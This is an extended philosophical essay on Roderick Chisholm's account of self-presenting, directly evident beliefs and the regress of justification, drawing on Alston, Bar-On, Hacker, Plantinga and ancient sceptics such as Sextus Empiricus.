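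According to Chisholm, the fact that a person has a certain belief or experience at present is enough to justify that person in thinking so. Facts about the moon don't justify belief in this way. The absence of life there makes the statement "There is no life on the moon" true, just as a man's believing something makes it true that he believes it. But the moon was just as lifeless in Socrates' time, when nobody had evidence about its oxygen, and its lifelessness didn't justify anyone in believing the statement.

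The formula does not explain why these facts are special. Alston thinks Chisholm's view is plausible only because we already assume, though Chisholm does not mention it, that our conscious states register with us very directly, with little or no chance of distortion. Alston would go further and say the view depends on our having a highly reliable way of forming beliefs about these states. Chisholm does not appeal to reliability. He thinks it is reasonable to trust a source only if one has grounds for thinking it reliable, and he wants to know what those grounds are.

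This matters for Klein's challenge to say how stopping at "because it does appear white to me" differs from stopping at "because it is Wednesday". An obvious difference is that the day of the week has nothing to do with whether something appears white to me, whereas its appearing white to me guarantees that my statement is true. If Klein asks whether this fact makes my statement more likely to be true, I can say "yes" without giving a new reason, since I am relying on the fact I have just stated. But even someone whose belief is false can say that it is justified by the fact that makes it true.

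### The same answer from someone who is mistaken

Imagine a man who sincerely says that he loves his brother but feels only a sense of duty. Asked what justifies him in thinking this, he replies, "The fact that I do love him." A man who really did love his brother would give the same answer with the same confidence. The answer therefore cannot show that the person who gives it is justified.

One reply to this objection is that nobody can be mistaken about such things. Alston (1971) classifies philosophers' differing views on this in *Varieties of Privileged Access*. Descartes and C. I. Lewis said that a person's beliefs about his own present experience cannot be false. A. C. Ewing was absolutely certain that he felt warm, and thought he ought to be certain, but saw no contradiction in the idea that he might be wrong. A. J. Ayer suggested that a person "may not be infallible, but still his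 word is sovereign", meaning that if he honestly stands by what he says about his present thoughts and feelings, nobody else is entitled to say that he is wrong.

Even the strongest of these claims would not make the words a proof, since a liar can repeat himself too. Ayer's rule would stop other people from correcting the mistaken man, but it would not make his statement true. Chisholm accepts only some statements about attitudes, so he could also exclude love from his list. But he would need a reason, and the repetition test does not supply one, because the man's answer has the form that the test requires.

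The objection is right about the words, but for Chisholm the justification comes from the fact they report. The mistaken man does not love his brother, so there is no such fact, and he cites a justification he does not have. The repetition test can at most identify the kind of statement that can end the questions. Whether a particular statement of that kind is justified depends on whether it is true.

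The owner of the clock could be justified in a false belief. But a statement at a stopping place is justified by the fact that makes it true, so a false statement has no such justification. The mistaken man must have some other justification or none, and he may be unable to tell that anything is wrong. This is awkward for a philosopher who says that justification depends on the evidence a person has and not on all the truths.

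### Being justified and showing that one is

How serious this problem is depends on what the regress requires. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, Alston complains that philosophers often confuse being justified with showing that one is justified. Being justified is a condition a person is in, whereas showing it is something she does, usually for someone else. Alston says that his dog knows it is about to go for a walk because it sees him getting out its chain, although it could never explain this to anyone. People are sometimes in the same position. I may have learned from an excellent authority that Louis IX reigned in the thirteenth century but no longer remember which authority it was. After watching Jones for a while, I may have good reason to think he is unsure of himself without being able to say what in his manner shows it.

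In *Two Types of Foundationalism*, Alston argues that the regress requires only that a person's beliefs be justified, not that she show this to anyone. If she holds a belief because of several others, she must be justified in each of these and in any further beliefs they depend on. Her beliefs therefore form a structure with many branches. She meets the requirement throughout if every branch ends in a belief that is justified without the help of other justified beliefs. These final beliefs do not have to be infallible or beyond doubt.

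If she had to show that each of her grounds was true, no experience could stop the regress. Alston says that to show a statement is true, a person must offer a ground that someone could accept without already accepting the statement, so repeating the statement never shows that it is true. Under the requirement, she would therefore need another ground for each ground, without end. Since nobody could ever show anything on these terms, Alston rejects the requirement. He compares the case to logic, where someone can prove a theorem without being able to prove that she has proved it.

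The mistaken man therefore does not prevent the regress from ending. Someone who really is appeared white to can be justified in thinking so, even if another person could say the same words falsely. But if Chisholm said only that the woman at the window is justified, whether or not she can find what justifies her, he would leave the Socratic question unanswered, just as the coherentist did. He also has to say that she can find it, since it is her own present experience, and that she can state it truly. She then does more than have a ground, though stating it does not show that she has it. This reply works for her but does not help the mistaken man, who thinks he has found a ground when he has not.

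A listener is in a different position from either of them. Bruce Aune argued in 1967 that no spontaneous claim, even about the speaker's own mind, is acceptable on its own merits, because "clear-headed men never accept a claim merely because it is made". They consider who made it and in what conditions. Alston agrees that *we* need such evidence before we accept what someone tells us about himself. But we need it because we have no access to his state except through him, so it does not follow that he needs it too.

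Alston also considers the charge that a foundationalist who reaches the end of his reasons can only repeat his last claim, "several times if necessary, and with increasing volume". He replies that the foundationalist can argue for a different claim, that he is justified in believing the last one. He might defend a general principle about which beliefs need no support from others, and then show that his belief falls under it. This answers a critic better than repetition does, and it is the kind of argument needed to answer Klein's question. So Chisholm goes too far when he writes that "there is nothing to say" except "I do believe so and so". There may be nothing else to cite as what makes the statement justified, but the foundationalist can still explain why a fact of this kind can justify it.

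Alston suspects that most philosophers who reject endless chains of reasons also confuse a belief's being justified with showing that it is justified, since they argue only that nobody could complete an infinite series of demonstrations. He therefore calls the case against endless chains the weakest part of the regress argument. He thinks beliefs can clearly be justified if every branch of their supporting reasons ends in a directly justified belief, but that it is unclear whether they can be if a branch never ends.

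## Is such a report justified by itself, or does it need no justification?

When someone can defend "This appears white to me" only by repeating it, we could say either that the statement justifies itself or that it is neither justified nor unjustified, so nobody should have asked for its justification. Chisholm says that these are "two different ways of saying the same thing". He admits that this sounds paradoxical, since the statement has a justification on the first description and none on the second.

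Chisholm thinks the difference between saying that such a report is justified by itself and saying that it needs no justification is "largely a verbal one". He contrasts this with a question about the Prime Mover, the source of all motion in an argument that goes back to Aristotle. If each moving thing gets its motion from another, and the series has a beginning, then the first mover might move itself, or it might be "neither in motion nor at rest". That difference is real, because only a first mover that moves itself is moving.

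For Chisholm, two points are essential whichever description we prefer. First, such statements can justify others. I may justify my claim that another man and I are unlikely to agree by saying that I believe that Socrates is mortal and he does not. Chisholm says that my statement about my belief can *be* a justification for something else even if it has none itself. Second, the statement ends the questions about justification. Someone who thinks it justifies itself will answer by repeating it, and someone who thinks it is neither justified nor unjustified will say that the question "should not arise".

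### A guess has no justification either

In *Review Essay of Dorit Bar-On's Speaking My Mind*, Byrne considers his belief that the philosopher Saul Kripke lectured on identity at Harvard. If he had never had any reason to believe this, he says, his belief would be "no better than a guess".

Byrne criticises the idea that reports of one's own states are secure because they cannot involve certain mistakes. If I feel thirsty, I do not first notice that someone is thirsty and then work out that it is me, so I cannot pick out the wrong person. Byrne replies that a belief can avoid a mistake merely by not resting on the relevant evidence. Someone who has never opened the phone book cannot have misread it, but this does not make his belief about a phone number any better.

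A report gains nothing by needing no justification unless something distinguishes it from a guess. Chisholm distinguishes an unjustified claim from one that is neither justified nor unjustified. Byrne's belief about Kripke is unjustified because he lacked evidence he could have had. Just as a number is neither awake nor asleep, a report that is neither justified nor unjustified is one to which the question of justification does not apply.

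It is then hard to see how the report could give other statements a justification that it lacks itself. Chisholm's example suggests an answer. Two facts make it likely that the other man and I disagree, that I believe Socrates is mortal and that he does not, and facts do not need justification. But I can rely on a fact only if I have some right to take it as one. A detective cannot draw conclusions from a fingerprint that she merely guesses is there. If I have a right to take it as a fact that I believe Socrates is mortal, then I am justified in thinking that I believe it. Alston calls a proposition of this kind "immediately justified". It is justified without support from another claim.

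The two descriptions also have different consequences for knowledge, because Chisholm holds that knowledge requires justification. If "This appears white to me" justifies itself, I can know that it is true. If it has no justification, by his standard I do not know it, and everything else I know rests partly on something I don't know.

The two descriptions also differ in what they imply about false statements. A man who wrongly says that he loves his brother has no fact to justify his statement. But if questions of justification do not arise for statements about one's own feelings, they do not arise for his, and the only thing wrong with his statement is that it is false. Chisholm could answer that he means both descriptions to cover only true statements. But then nobody can tell that a question "should not arise" without first knowing that the statement is true. The descriptions are equivalent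 as ways of stopping the questions, but not as ways of deciding whether a person who has stopped there knows anything.

### "I am in pain"

Some philosophers have good reasons for preferring to say that the question does not arise. In a note, Chisholm refers to an article by Norman Malcolm on knowledge of other minds. Malcolm played an important part in defending Wittgenstein's philosophy in America, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*. Wittgenstein held that nobody can say that he *knows* he is in pain, except perhaps as a joke.

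The British philosopher P. M. S. Hacker defends this view in *Of Knowledge and of Knowing That Someone Is in Pain*. If a man said "Perhaps I am in pain, but I rather doubt it", he argues, we would not know what he meant. Hacker compares this to castling in draughts, where no such move exists. He argues that certainty makes sense only where doubt does, so it makes no sense to call the man certain of his pain either. Hacker also says that people ordinarily use the word "know" to find out who can answer a question, or how a speaker came to be in a position to say something. "I saw it" is a typical reply to "How do you know?", but a man with toothache has no similar reply.

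On this view, someone who says "It hurts" is expressing his pain, not reporting something he has found out. Children cry when they are hurt, and later they learn to say "It hurts" as well. Hacker calls such utterances "acculturated extensions of natural pain-behaviour", and philosophers call them avowals. We normally believe a sincere avowal because it is a manifestation of the pain, as a groan is, and not because the speaker has inspected his own mind. An avowal therefore needs no more justification than a groan does.

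Chisholm thinks ordinary English tempts philosophers to conclude that talk of justification makes no sense here. "I believe that I believe that Johnson is a good president" suggests that the speaker has not made up his mind, so it sounds wrong to say that a man who firmly believes that Socrates is mortal is justified in believing that he believes it. Chisholm lets these philosophers call the statement neither justified nor unjustified, without trying to prove them wrong, because people can still reason from it and it still ends the questions about justification.

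This is too generous to the simplest version of the view, on which "I am in pain" does only what a groan does and is neither true nor false. Nobody can reason from a groan. Byrne points out that "If I'm feeling sick then I'm trying to disguise it" makes sense, whereas "If yuk!" does not. The simple view of belief is no better. It treats "I believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction" as a cautious way of saying that Iraq had them, so the statement is false if there were no weapons, even if the speaker believed in them. It would also turn Chisholm's example into "Socrates is mortal, and he does not believe it", which tells us nothing about what *I* believe and so gives no reason to expect that the two of us will disagree.

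Hacker departs from the simple view by granting that what a person says in an avowal can be true or false, and can imply or contradict other statements. When Crispin Wright called the expressive account "a dead duck" in 1998, Hacker answered that critics had misunderstood it, partly by treating belief like pain. People learn to say "I believe" only after they have learned to make assertions, and someone who says it takes responsibility for what he believes. Emotions are different again, because people often deceive themselves about them. These differences are a good reason to be cautious about Chisholm's single list of believing, hoping, loving and hating. But because Hacker allows that avowals can be true, people can reason from them, as Chisholm requires. Hacker still denies that "I am in pain" ordinarily states something the speaker knows.

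In *Expression and Meaning*, Dorit Bar-On, the best-known recent defender of an expressive account, describes a puzzle about avowals such as "I am in pain." Asking for reasons for them seems out of place, and they seem to have no basis in evidence, yet people treat them as a model of privileged knowledge. According to Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind*, a person who makes an avowal directly expresses the state it tells of, and does not merely report it. She distinguishes the act of speaking, which expresses the pain as a groan would, from the sentence spoken, which is true or false in the ordinary way.

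*Why Do We Need an Expressivist Account of Self-Knowledge* (2026) explains how Bar-On gets from there to knowledge. The speaker also expresses her belief that she is in pain, and this belief counts as knowledge because the pain itself is its ground. This is very close to Chisholm's view that the fact that makes the statement true also justifies it. Whether it amounts to a theory of knowledge is still disputed. Byrne complained that Bar-On mainly explains why people *presume* that avowals are true. In *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (Bar-On and Wright 2023), a book-length debate with Wright, she answers the charge that her account lacks an adequate epistemology.

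The 2026 paper raises a further problem, which matters here because a person can silently ask herself Chisholm's question. A stoical spy may know that she is in pain and never show it. Bar-On replies that she can express the pain in a thought. The paper objects that it is doubtful whether thinking expresses anything, and that the spy would first have to know about the thought, which starts a new regress. It proposes instead that she is *disposed* to express her pain and is aware of this disposition. But we can ask what justifies her in thinking that she has the disposition. The paper compares her awareness of it to people's normal awareness of their own voluntary actions, so the account still ends with something she knows about herself without further evidence.

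### Knowing that honey tastes sweet to me

Ancient philosophers disagreed about whether a report of an appearance is a claim to know something. Chisholm discusses one of them in *Sextus Empiricus and Modern Empiricism* (1941), where he finds a "striking parallel" between Sextus and the scientific empiricists of his own time. One of Sextus's main contributions, in Chisholm's view, was his discussion of appearances and how they relate to common-sense claims to knowledge. Chisholm thought Sextus recognised the importance of the given and did not deny it.

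O'Keefe (2011), in *The Cyrenaics vs. the Pyrrhonists on Knowledge of Appearances*, argues that this reading fits a different school. The Cyrenaics, who held that pleasure is the goal of life, said that we have infallible knowledge of our own affections but cannot know the things that cause them. They invented strange expressions to avoid mentioning these causes. A person tasting honey should say "I am sweetened", and someone with jaundice, to whom things supposedly look yellow, is "moved yellowly". O'Keefe thinks they had much the same motive as Chisholm, who wrote of being "appeared to" in some way in order to report only what is present in the experience.

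Sextus does not try to isolate anything of the kind. He says that *honey* seems sweet to him, and is just as willing to say that cannibalism seems impious or an argument seems strong. Many of his reports are like the remark about General de Gaulle's success, which Chisholm set aside as a statement of belief.

Sextus calls an appearance *azētētos*, which some scholars take to mean "immune from inquiry". Barney (1992), in *Appearances and Impressions*, replies that the word can mean "not investigated", as when an ancient medical writer warns doctors not to leave any symptom unexamined. She adds that only someone with a theory of the mind could claim that his experiences are by nature beyond dispute, and a sceptic should not have such a theory.

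Augustine sides with the Cyrenaics in *Contra Academicos* (386), because he claims to *know* that something tastes sweet to him. Sextus describes Augustine's opponents, the Academic sceptics, as asserting that nothing can be known. If that is what they asserted, any piece of knowledge refutes them, even knowledge about a taste. But Cicero's *Academica* (in the translation on Attalus) describes a more careful Academic. He is "not a statue carved out of stone", so many things seem true to him and he acts on them, but he does not assent to them. He could say that the honey seems sweet without adding "I know".

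### Are Sextus's reports beliefs?

The main evidence is a passage in which Sextus says that sceptics assent to the feelings that appearances force on them. A sceptic who is hot, for example, would not say "I think I am not heated". But sceptics refuse to assent to the unclear matters that the sciences investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four ways of understanding the assent to feelings, which we can apply to the honey.

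| Scholar | What the sceptic does when honey appears sweet to him | Is this a belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Frede | He accepts that honey is sweet because it strikes him so, not because of an argument | Yes, about honey |
| Myles Burnyeat | He acknowledges his experience, in words that are neither true nor false | No |
| Jonathan Barnes | He expresses his experience, as "ouch!" expresses pain | No |
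| Gail Fine and Casey Perin | He accepts that honey appears sweet to him | Yes, about how it appears |

The encyclopedia favours Frede's interpretation, because Sextus borrows his terms from the Stoics. For the Stoics, someone who assents to the impression that there is an apple believes that there is an apple, not that he has an impression of one. Gisela Striker thinks that whether the sceptic described by Burnyeat and Barnes has beliefs is partly a matter of terminology, since his acknowledgements guide his actions.

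Barnes's reading, which makes Sextus a forerunner of Wittgenstein, is the hardest to accept. As Barney points out, the sceptic spends much of his time going through arguments, and his remark that two of them appear equally strong is nothing like a cry of pain. She compares his reports to verdicts. When a jury says "Guilty", nobody can deny that it has found the defendant guilty, although a later court may overturn the finding. She also cites the philosopher Anaxagoras, who said that snow did not even *appear* white to him because he knew that it was frozen water and that water was black. His theory could hardly have changed a bare sensation, so the appearance he lacked must have been a kind of judgement.

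Only Fine and Perin attribute to Sextus the belief that interests Chisholm, and having this belief is not the same as claiming to know that it is true. O'Keefe thinks Sextus could avoid claiming to know this whether or not he has beliefs, and he illustrates how with an imagined conversation. A philosopher asks a sceptic what colour a table is, and the sceptic says that it seems red to him. The philosopher insists that he must at least *know* how it seems. The sceptic replies that it quite obviously does seem red, but that he has no opinion on whether he knows this. He says it seems red because he cannot help it, just as he cannot help shivering when he is cold. Some ancient sceptics apparently went further, since the physician Galen complained of "oafish Pyrrhonists" who said that they did not securely know their own affections.

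The sceptic can therefore make the statement that ends Chisholm's questions, and even repeat it when asked to justify it, without granting that it is knowledge. Chisholm can reply that if honey appears sweet to Sextus, that fact justifies Sextus in thinking so, whatever he says about knowledge. But Chisholm is then assuming that facts about how things appear to a person justify that person in believing them. Sextus would treat that as one more philosophical theory and look for an equally strong argument against it.

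## What does having the experience make evident?

Chisholm holds that when honey appears sweet to a man, that fact justifies him in thinking that it appears sweet. In *Theory of Knowledge* he tried to state this precisely in a series of definitions, which he kept revising. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the 1977 edition's version.

### From "more reasonable" to "evident"

A person who considers a proposition can accept it, deny it or withhold judgement, as a theist, an atheist and an agnostic do with the proposition that God exists. Chisholm's basic idea is that one of these attitudes can be *more reasonable* for a person than another at a given time. He leaves the phrase undefined but explains it by what he calls an intellectual requirement, that everyone should try their best to accept the propositions they consider if and only if they are true. We have to balance believing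 truths against avoiding mistakes, because believing everything would achieve only the first and believing nothing only the second. If I see a small furry animal in the distance and can't tell what it is, believing that it is a dog may be more reasonable than denying it, but withholding judgement is more reasonable still.

Chisholm uses such comparisons to define five levels of justification, which run here from the weakest to the strongest.

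| Level | When a proposition reaches it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some presumption in its favour | Accepting it is more reasonable than accepting its negation | The Pope will be in Rome on 5 October five years from now |
| Acceptable | Withholding it is not more reasonable than accepting it | I see something red (when I seem to, but the lighting is questionable) |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Accepting it is more reasonable than withholding it | The President is in Washington today (when I saw him there yesterday and he is usually there) |
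| Evident | It is beyond reasonable doubt, and only something certain is more reasonable to accept | There is a clock on the mantelpiece (when its owner is looking straight at it) |
| Certain | It is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to accept | I feel sad (when I do) |

A proposition that reaches one level also reaches all the levels below it. A person knows a proposition only if it is evident to them, so someone who relies on having seen the President yesterday does not know that the President is in Washington today, even if he is.

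"Certain" here describes what a person has a right to believe. In *Person and Object* (1976), Chisholm distinguishes this from *feeling* certain, which depends on how strong a conviction is. A gambler may feel certain that he will win, but it is not certain for him that he will. Certainty in Chisholm's sense is the highest rank a proposition can have, but it does not mean that a mistake is impossible.

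The definition of "evident" implies that if two propositions are evident but not certain, neither can be more reasonable than the other, because the more reasonable one would have to be certain. Everything I know about clocks and trees therefore has the same rank, just below what I know about my own feelings.

The 1966 edition did not allow for this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that edition called a proposition evident only if no other proposition was more reasonable to believe, which is how the 1977 edition defines "certain". In both editions, a person can know a proposition only if it is evident to her. Under the 1966 definition, the clock's owner could therefore know that the clock was on the mantelpiece only if nothing, not even "I feel sad", was more reasonable for her to believe.

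### Self-presenting and directly evident

Chisholm defines the propositions at which the Socratic questions end. A proposition is *self-presenting* for a person at a certain time if it is true at that time and, necessarily, if it is true at that time then it is evident to that person. Suppose a lecturer sees a crowded room. "There are many people here" is not self-presenting for him, because they could be there without his knowing it. "I seem to see many people" is self-presenting, if Chisholm is right that he could not seem to see them without this being evident to him. The definition does not guarantee that there are any self-presenting propositions, so Chisholm has to persuade us with examples that there are.

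"I exist" is not self-presenting, because I also exist in a dreamless sleep, when nothing is evident to me. Yet it would be strange to leave it out of the foundations of what I know. Chisholm therefore defines a wider class. A proposition is *directly evident* to a person if it is not a necessary truth and there is some self-presenting proposition that nobody could accept without accepting it too. Nobody could accept "I am thinking" without accepting "I exist", so whenever I am thinking, it is directly evident to me that I exist.

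The terms are confusing because Chisholm changed them without revising all of his text to match. Alston points out that "directly evident" in the 1966 edition meant roughly what "self-presenting" meant in the 1977 edition, and that the second edition reprints passages from the first in which "directly evident" still has its old meaning. Near the beginning of the book, Chisholm also describes the directly evident as whatever is evident without being made so by other evident things. That description doesn't specify what makes it evident, whereas a self-presenting proposition is evident because it is true.

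Chisholm found the idea in Leibniz, who held that our immediate awareness of our own existence and thoughts gives us the first truths of fact, which correspond to the first truths of reason, such as "A is A". Neither kind can be proved, and Leibniz called both immediate. The term "self-presenting" comes from the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong. Chisholm also cites Meinong's teacher, Franz Brentano, for the view that the only individual thing a person can know about in this direct way is himself. *Person and Object* defends this view by asking for a counterexample, which would be a state that was not a state of me but that could not exist without my knowing directly that it did.

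### What Chisholm revised

In *The Directly Evident* (1979), Chisholm said that the theory he had been defending rested on "a mistaken general presupposition". The changes he made soon afterwards suggest that this was probably the presupposition that direct knowledge of oneself is knowledge of a proposition. In 1977 he took what presents itself to be a proposition, but in *The Foundations of Knowing* (1982) he took it to be a property, such as being sad, which a person can attribute to himself. The case of a man who has lost his memory shows why this might be better. He can know that he himself is sad although he has forgotten his name and everything else that would identify him. It is hard to say which proposition he then accepts, but easier to say which property he attributes to himself.

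| Year | What presents itself | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | A state, such as a belief or a way of being appeared to | It is evident to the person that he is in it ("evident" still being the highest rank) |
| 1976 | A state of affairs, such as his feeling depressed | It is certain for him |
| 1977 | A true proposition, such as "I feel depressed" | It is evident to him |
| 1982 | A property, such as being sad | If he has it and considers whether he does, it is certain for him that he does |
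| 1986 | A "purely psychological" property | If he has it and attributes it to himself, the attribution is evident in the strongest sense |
| 1989 | A psychological state, such as being appeared to in some way | The proposition that he is in it is certain for him |

The 1982 version also changes what "self-presenting" means. A property is now self-presenting if, necessarily, anyone who has it and considers whether he has it believes that he has it. This definition covers only belief. Chisholm adds justification in a separate principle, which states that such a belief is certain, the highest rank of justification. In 1977 a proposition that was not evident could not count as self-presenting, so the only question was whether there were any self-presenting propositions. In 1982 we can grant that sad people who consider whether they are sad always believe that they are, and still ask why this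 belief should count as certain.

Alvin Plantinga, in *Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, argues that on Chisholm's own account, having an experience cannot make a belief about it evident. If "I am sad" is certain for me, then accepting it fulfils my intellectual requirement at least as well as accepting anything else would. But Plantinga holds that I can try to fulfil a duty by doing something only if I could also consider doing it and not do it. According to Chisholm, if I am sad and consider whether I am, I must believe that I am. Plantinga concludes that believing it is not a way of doing my duty, just as falling is not when someone has pushed me off a wall.

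This is a strong objection to explaining "more reasonable" by duty, but it does not show that I lack justification for thinking I am sad. Chisholm later gave up the explanation. *Post-Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, the next chapter of Plantinga's book, quotes him as saying that he had written "incautiously" when he made finding truth and avoiding error our primary intellectual duties, and that he should have said our duty is to believe reasonably. If that is our duty, duty can no longer explain what is reasonable. In a 1986 "Self-Profile", Chisholm compared attitudes by their value, holding that it is better in itself to be in a certain state of mind and hold one belief than to be in that state and hold another. A belief can be good in this way even if the person could not help having it. Plantinga complains that many different things are valuable in themselves and that Chisholm does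 not say which kind of value he means.

### Feeling tired and knowing that I feel tired

Throughout these revisions, Chisholm's definitions are about what a state of mind makes evident or certain. Alston noticed in 1980 that Chisholm's Socratic question, "What justification do I have for thinking I *know* this?", is about something else. Suppose I feel tired. By the 1977 definition, this fact makes it evident to me that I feel tired. By the formula for a stopping place, the same fact justifies me in thinking that I know that I feel tired, which is a claim about how well justified I am rather than about my body or mood. Alston calls the definition the "lower level" account and the formula the "higher level" account.

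In a single passage, Chisholm moves between the proposition that someone has a belief and the proposition that he knows he has it. He imagines a man who believes that Albuquerque is in New Mexico and who asks what justifies him in thinking he knows that he believes it. The man answers that he does believe it, and Chisholm comments that the man has justified a proposition merely by repeating it. But the man asked about the proposition that he *knows* he has the belief, and his answer states only that he has it.

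Alston finds the lower-level claim plausible. It is much harder to accept that feeling tired justifies me in thinking it *evident* that I feel tired. By Chisholm's definition, I would be thinking that accepting "I feel tired" is more reasonable for me than withholding it, and that any proposition more reasonable for me to accept than that one is certain.

Calling one attitude more reasonable than another is an evaluation. Alston argues that I am justified in an evaluation only if I have some reason to think a valid standard supports it. I need not have consciously considered this reason or be able to put it into words. But merely being tired, or wanting a glass of water, does not give me even an unarticulated reason of this kind.

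The rest of the definition requires even more, because it ranks one proposition against all the others I might believe. Alston says that to be justified in such a ranking, I would need to have surveyed these propositions, or at least to know what a survey would tell me. He argues that simply wanting water doesn't provide this, since otherwise "the humblest thirster after drink would be a master of epistemology".

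The demand for a survey is a little too strong. A teacher who sees a score of 100 out of 100 can know, without looking at the other papers, that no pupil did better. I might know in the same way, without comparing it with my other beliefs, that nothing outranks a report of a present feeling. But the teacher has to know that 100 is the highest possible mark, and I would have to know a general principle about reports of feelings. I do not learn that principle by feeling tired, so Alston's conclusion stands.

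I can also feel tired without knowing that I do. Chisholm holds that nobody knows a proposition without accepting it, and Alston observes in a note that Chisholm's system does not require people to accept everything that is self-presenting for them. I might fail to notice something that is "staring me in the face". Chisholm could add that I believe that I am tired, which is another fact about my present state of mind, but then the answer to the Socratic question is no longer "simply the fact" that I am tired.

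### Does knowing bring knowledge that one knows?

Chisholm may have thought that whatever makes a self-presenting proposition evident must also justify the person in thinking that he knows it, in which case he did not confuse the levels. He never states this link, so Alston looks for something in the book that would support it.

The KK thesis, which states that one cannot know something without knowing that one knows it, would help here. Strictly, the thesis does not specify what justifies the higher-level belief that one knows, which might always have a justification of its own. But if I could never know that I feel relieved without knowing that I know it, we would need to explain why this extra justification was always present. It would be simpler to suppose that none is needed.

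Chisholm rejects the KK thesis, because a person can know things before he has the concepts of knowledge and evidence. He replaces it with weaker principles, which apply only to people who consider the higher-level question:

- If a proposition is evident to someone, and he considers whether it is evident, then it is evident to him that it is evident.
- If a proposition is evident to someone, and he considers whether he knows it, then it is evident to him that he knows it.
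- If someone knows a proposition, and considers whether he knows it, then he knows that he knows it.

Alston finds Chisholm's arguments for the last of these "extremely obscure", but he is willing to grant all three. The three still do not provide the link, because they do not specify what makes the higher-level proposition evident. Since they require a person to consider the question, it is also no longer puzzling where an extra justification might come from. If I consider whether it is evident to me that I feel relieved, I may recognise that "I feel relieved" reports a present feeling, and that such reports are evident when they are true. Merely feeling relieved would not have given me this reason.

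Gilbert Harman suggested a way to bring the levels closer together. If the first principle holds necessarily, then my feeling relieved and my considering the matter are together enough to make the higher-level proposition evident. Both are states of my own mind, so the higher-level proposition would be directly evident too. Alston replied that this does not show that the *feeling* makes it evident. He is right, because Harman's argument also needs the fact that I am considering the matter.

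### What Chisholm would lose by dropping the higher claim

Alston advises Chisholm to give up the claim that a feeling justifies a person in thinking that he knows he has it. The Socratic question would become "What justification do I have for thinking that I feel tired?", and the answer would be "the fact that I do". The regress would still end, because "I feel tired" would be evident without support from any other evident proposition. Chisholm could also keep his three principles about people who consider whether they know something.

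For the 1977 text, this would mean keeping the official definition and correcting the discussion around it. The 1964 essay would need more work, because its definition of a self-justifying statement includes the higher-level claim. Chisholm would have to say that the truth of such a statement justifies a person in *believing* it, and change "justified in thinking we know" to "justified in believing" in his thesis that knowledge has a foundation. Neither change weakens the argument about the regress.

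It is less clear that the character of Chisholm's method would stay the same, although Alston says it would. Answering the reworded question shows the owner of the clock what her beliefs rest on, but not why this basis is good enough for knowledge, which Chisholm also wanted his questions to bring out. She can still ask why, and her answer will have to include a principle about reports of present experience. Chisholm would therefore have to separate two results that he had presented as one: that the series of grounds stops at such reports, and that we know them to be true.

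Chisholm might also have to take more seriously the rival view that a reliable process can justify a belief. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, Alston argues that philosophers who confuse levels of justification consider too few ways in which a belief could be justified without support from other beliefs. One possibility is that a reliable process in the brain justifies a belief by producing it. People usually have no idea how reliable such a process is, so its reliability does not justify them in thinking that their belief is justified. Anyone who expects the same fact to justify both the belief and the thought that it is justified will dismiss reliability. If Chisholm gives up that expectation, he needs a different argument against the rival view.

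He does have one, his insistence on having grounds before trusting a source. Alston takes this to reflect a general demand that a person be justified in believing that whatever justifies his belief exists. Self-presenting propositions automatically meet this demand, since the fact that justifies me in thinking that I am tired is one that is evident to me. (Alston argues that Chisholm's principles for perception and memory do not meet it.)

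Chisholm never gave up the idea behind the demand. In the 1989 edition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes his view, internalism, as the assumption that a person can find out whether any of his beliefs is justified "merely by reflecting upon his own conscious state". On this assumption, I must be able to find a justification for "I know that I feel tired" when I reflect, but it need not be the feeling of tiredness that justifies "I feel tired". Chisholm can follow Alston's advice and remain an internalist, but he then has to explain what a person finds by reflecting.

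### Tired without the concept of tiredness

Chisholm's reason for rejecting the KK thesis creates a problem for his own definition. He insists that a proposition cannot be evident to a person who does not understand it. His basic comparison includes the same condition, because accepting a proposition can be more reasonable for me than withholding it only if I can grasp it. So someone who lacks the concept of knowledge can know things without it being evident to him that he knows them.

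The same reasoning applies to a newborn baby who feels tired. To understand the proposition that she feels tired, she would need some concept of tiredness and some way of thinking about herself. She has neither, so it is not evident to her that she feels tired.

The problem is not limited to babies, though Chisholm might be content to say that they have no directly evident knowledge. His definition requires that, *necessarily*, if I feel tired then it is evident to me that I do. But I was once a baby, and a brain injury might leave me able to feel tired but unable to think about it. If I could be in that situation now, then "I feel tired" is not self-presenting for me now, even though I am uninjured and fully understand it. Critics have attacked the word "necessarily" with other cases too, but this one relies only on what Chisholm himself says.

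Having a belief, like having a feeling, does not always make it evident to a person that she has it. A small child can believe that there is milk in her cup before she has the concept of belief. She understands the proposition that there is milk in her cup, but not the proposition that she believes this, so it is not evident to her that she believes it.

In *Person and Object*, Chisholm writes that if a stone were to feel depressed, it would be certain for the stone that it felt depressed, because the nature of the feeling guarantees this. But given his condition about understanding, the stone would also need to grasp a proposition about itself and depression, and it is hard to see how a feeling could provide that understanding.

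Chisholm could drop the condition about understanding. But then he would have to say that it is more reasonable for a baby to accept a proposition she cannot accept than to withhold it. He could instead deny that anyone can feel tired without having the concept of tiredness, but that denial is not believable.

The 1982 principle handles these cases better. Under it, being sad makes it certain for a person that he is sad only if he also considers whether he is. A baby cannot consider this, so she is no longer a counterexample, and neither is the adult with a brain injury. The 1986 version has a similar effect, because nobody can attribute a property to himself without some grasp of it.

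The drawback of the new condition is that sadness alone no longer makes anything certain, since the person must also consider whether he is sad. This matters less than it seems to, because considering a question is not evidence about the answer. A traveller must be able to read a railway timetable to learn anything from it, but her evidence is the timetable, not her ability to read. Similarly, a person must be able to think about his sadness before it can justify him in believing anything, but the sadness is what justifies him. The new condition does not make the justification circular again, since he can consider whether he is sad without already being justified in thinking so. Anyone who asks what justifies him in thinking that he is sad is already considering whether he is, so he meets the condition whenever the Socratic question comes up.

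The difference between the 1977 definition and the 1982 principle matters more for people who are not considering their experience. The owner of the clock usually thinks about the time, not about how the clock appears to her. By the 1977 definition, how she was being appeared to was evident to her whether she thought about it or not, so her belief about the clock always had something evident to support it. The 1982 principle guarantees nothing about her experience until she considers it. If she knows that the clock is there without ever having considered how she is appeared to, then either the way she is appeared to is evident to her for some reason that the principle does not give, or the experience itself can support her belief even though no proposition about it is yet evident to her.

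## Can an experience be described without comparing it with others?

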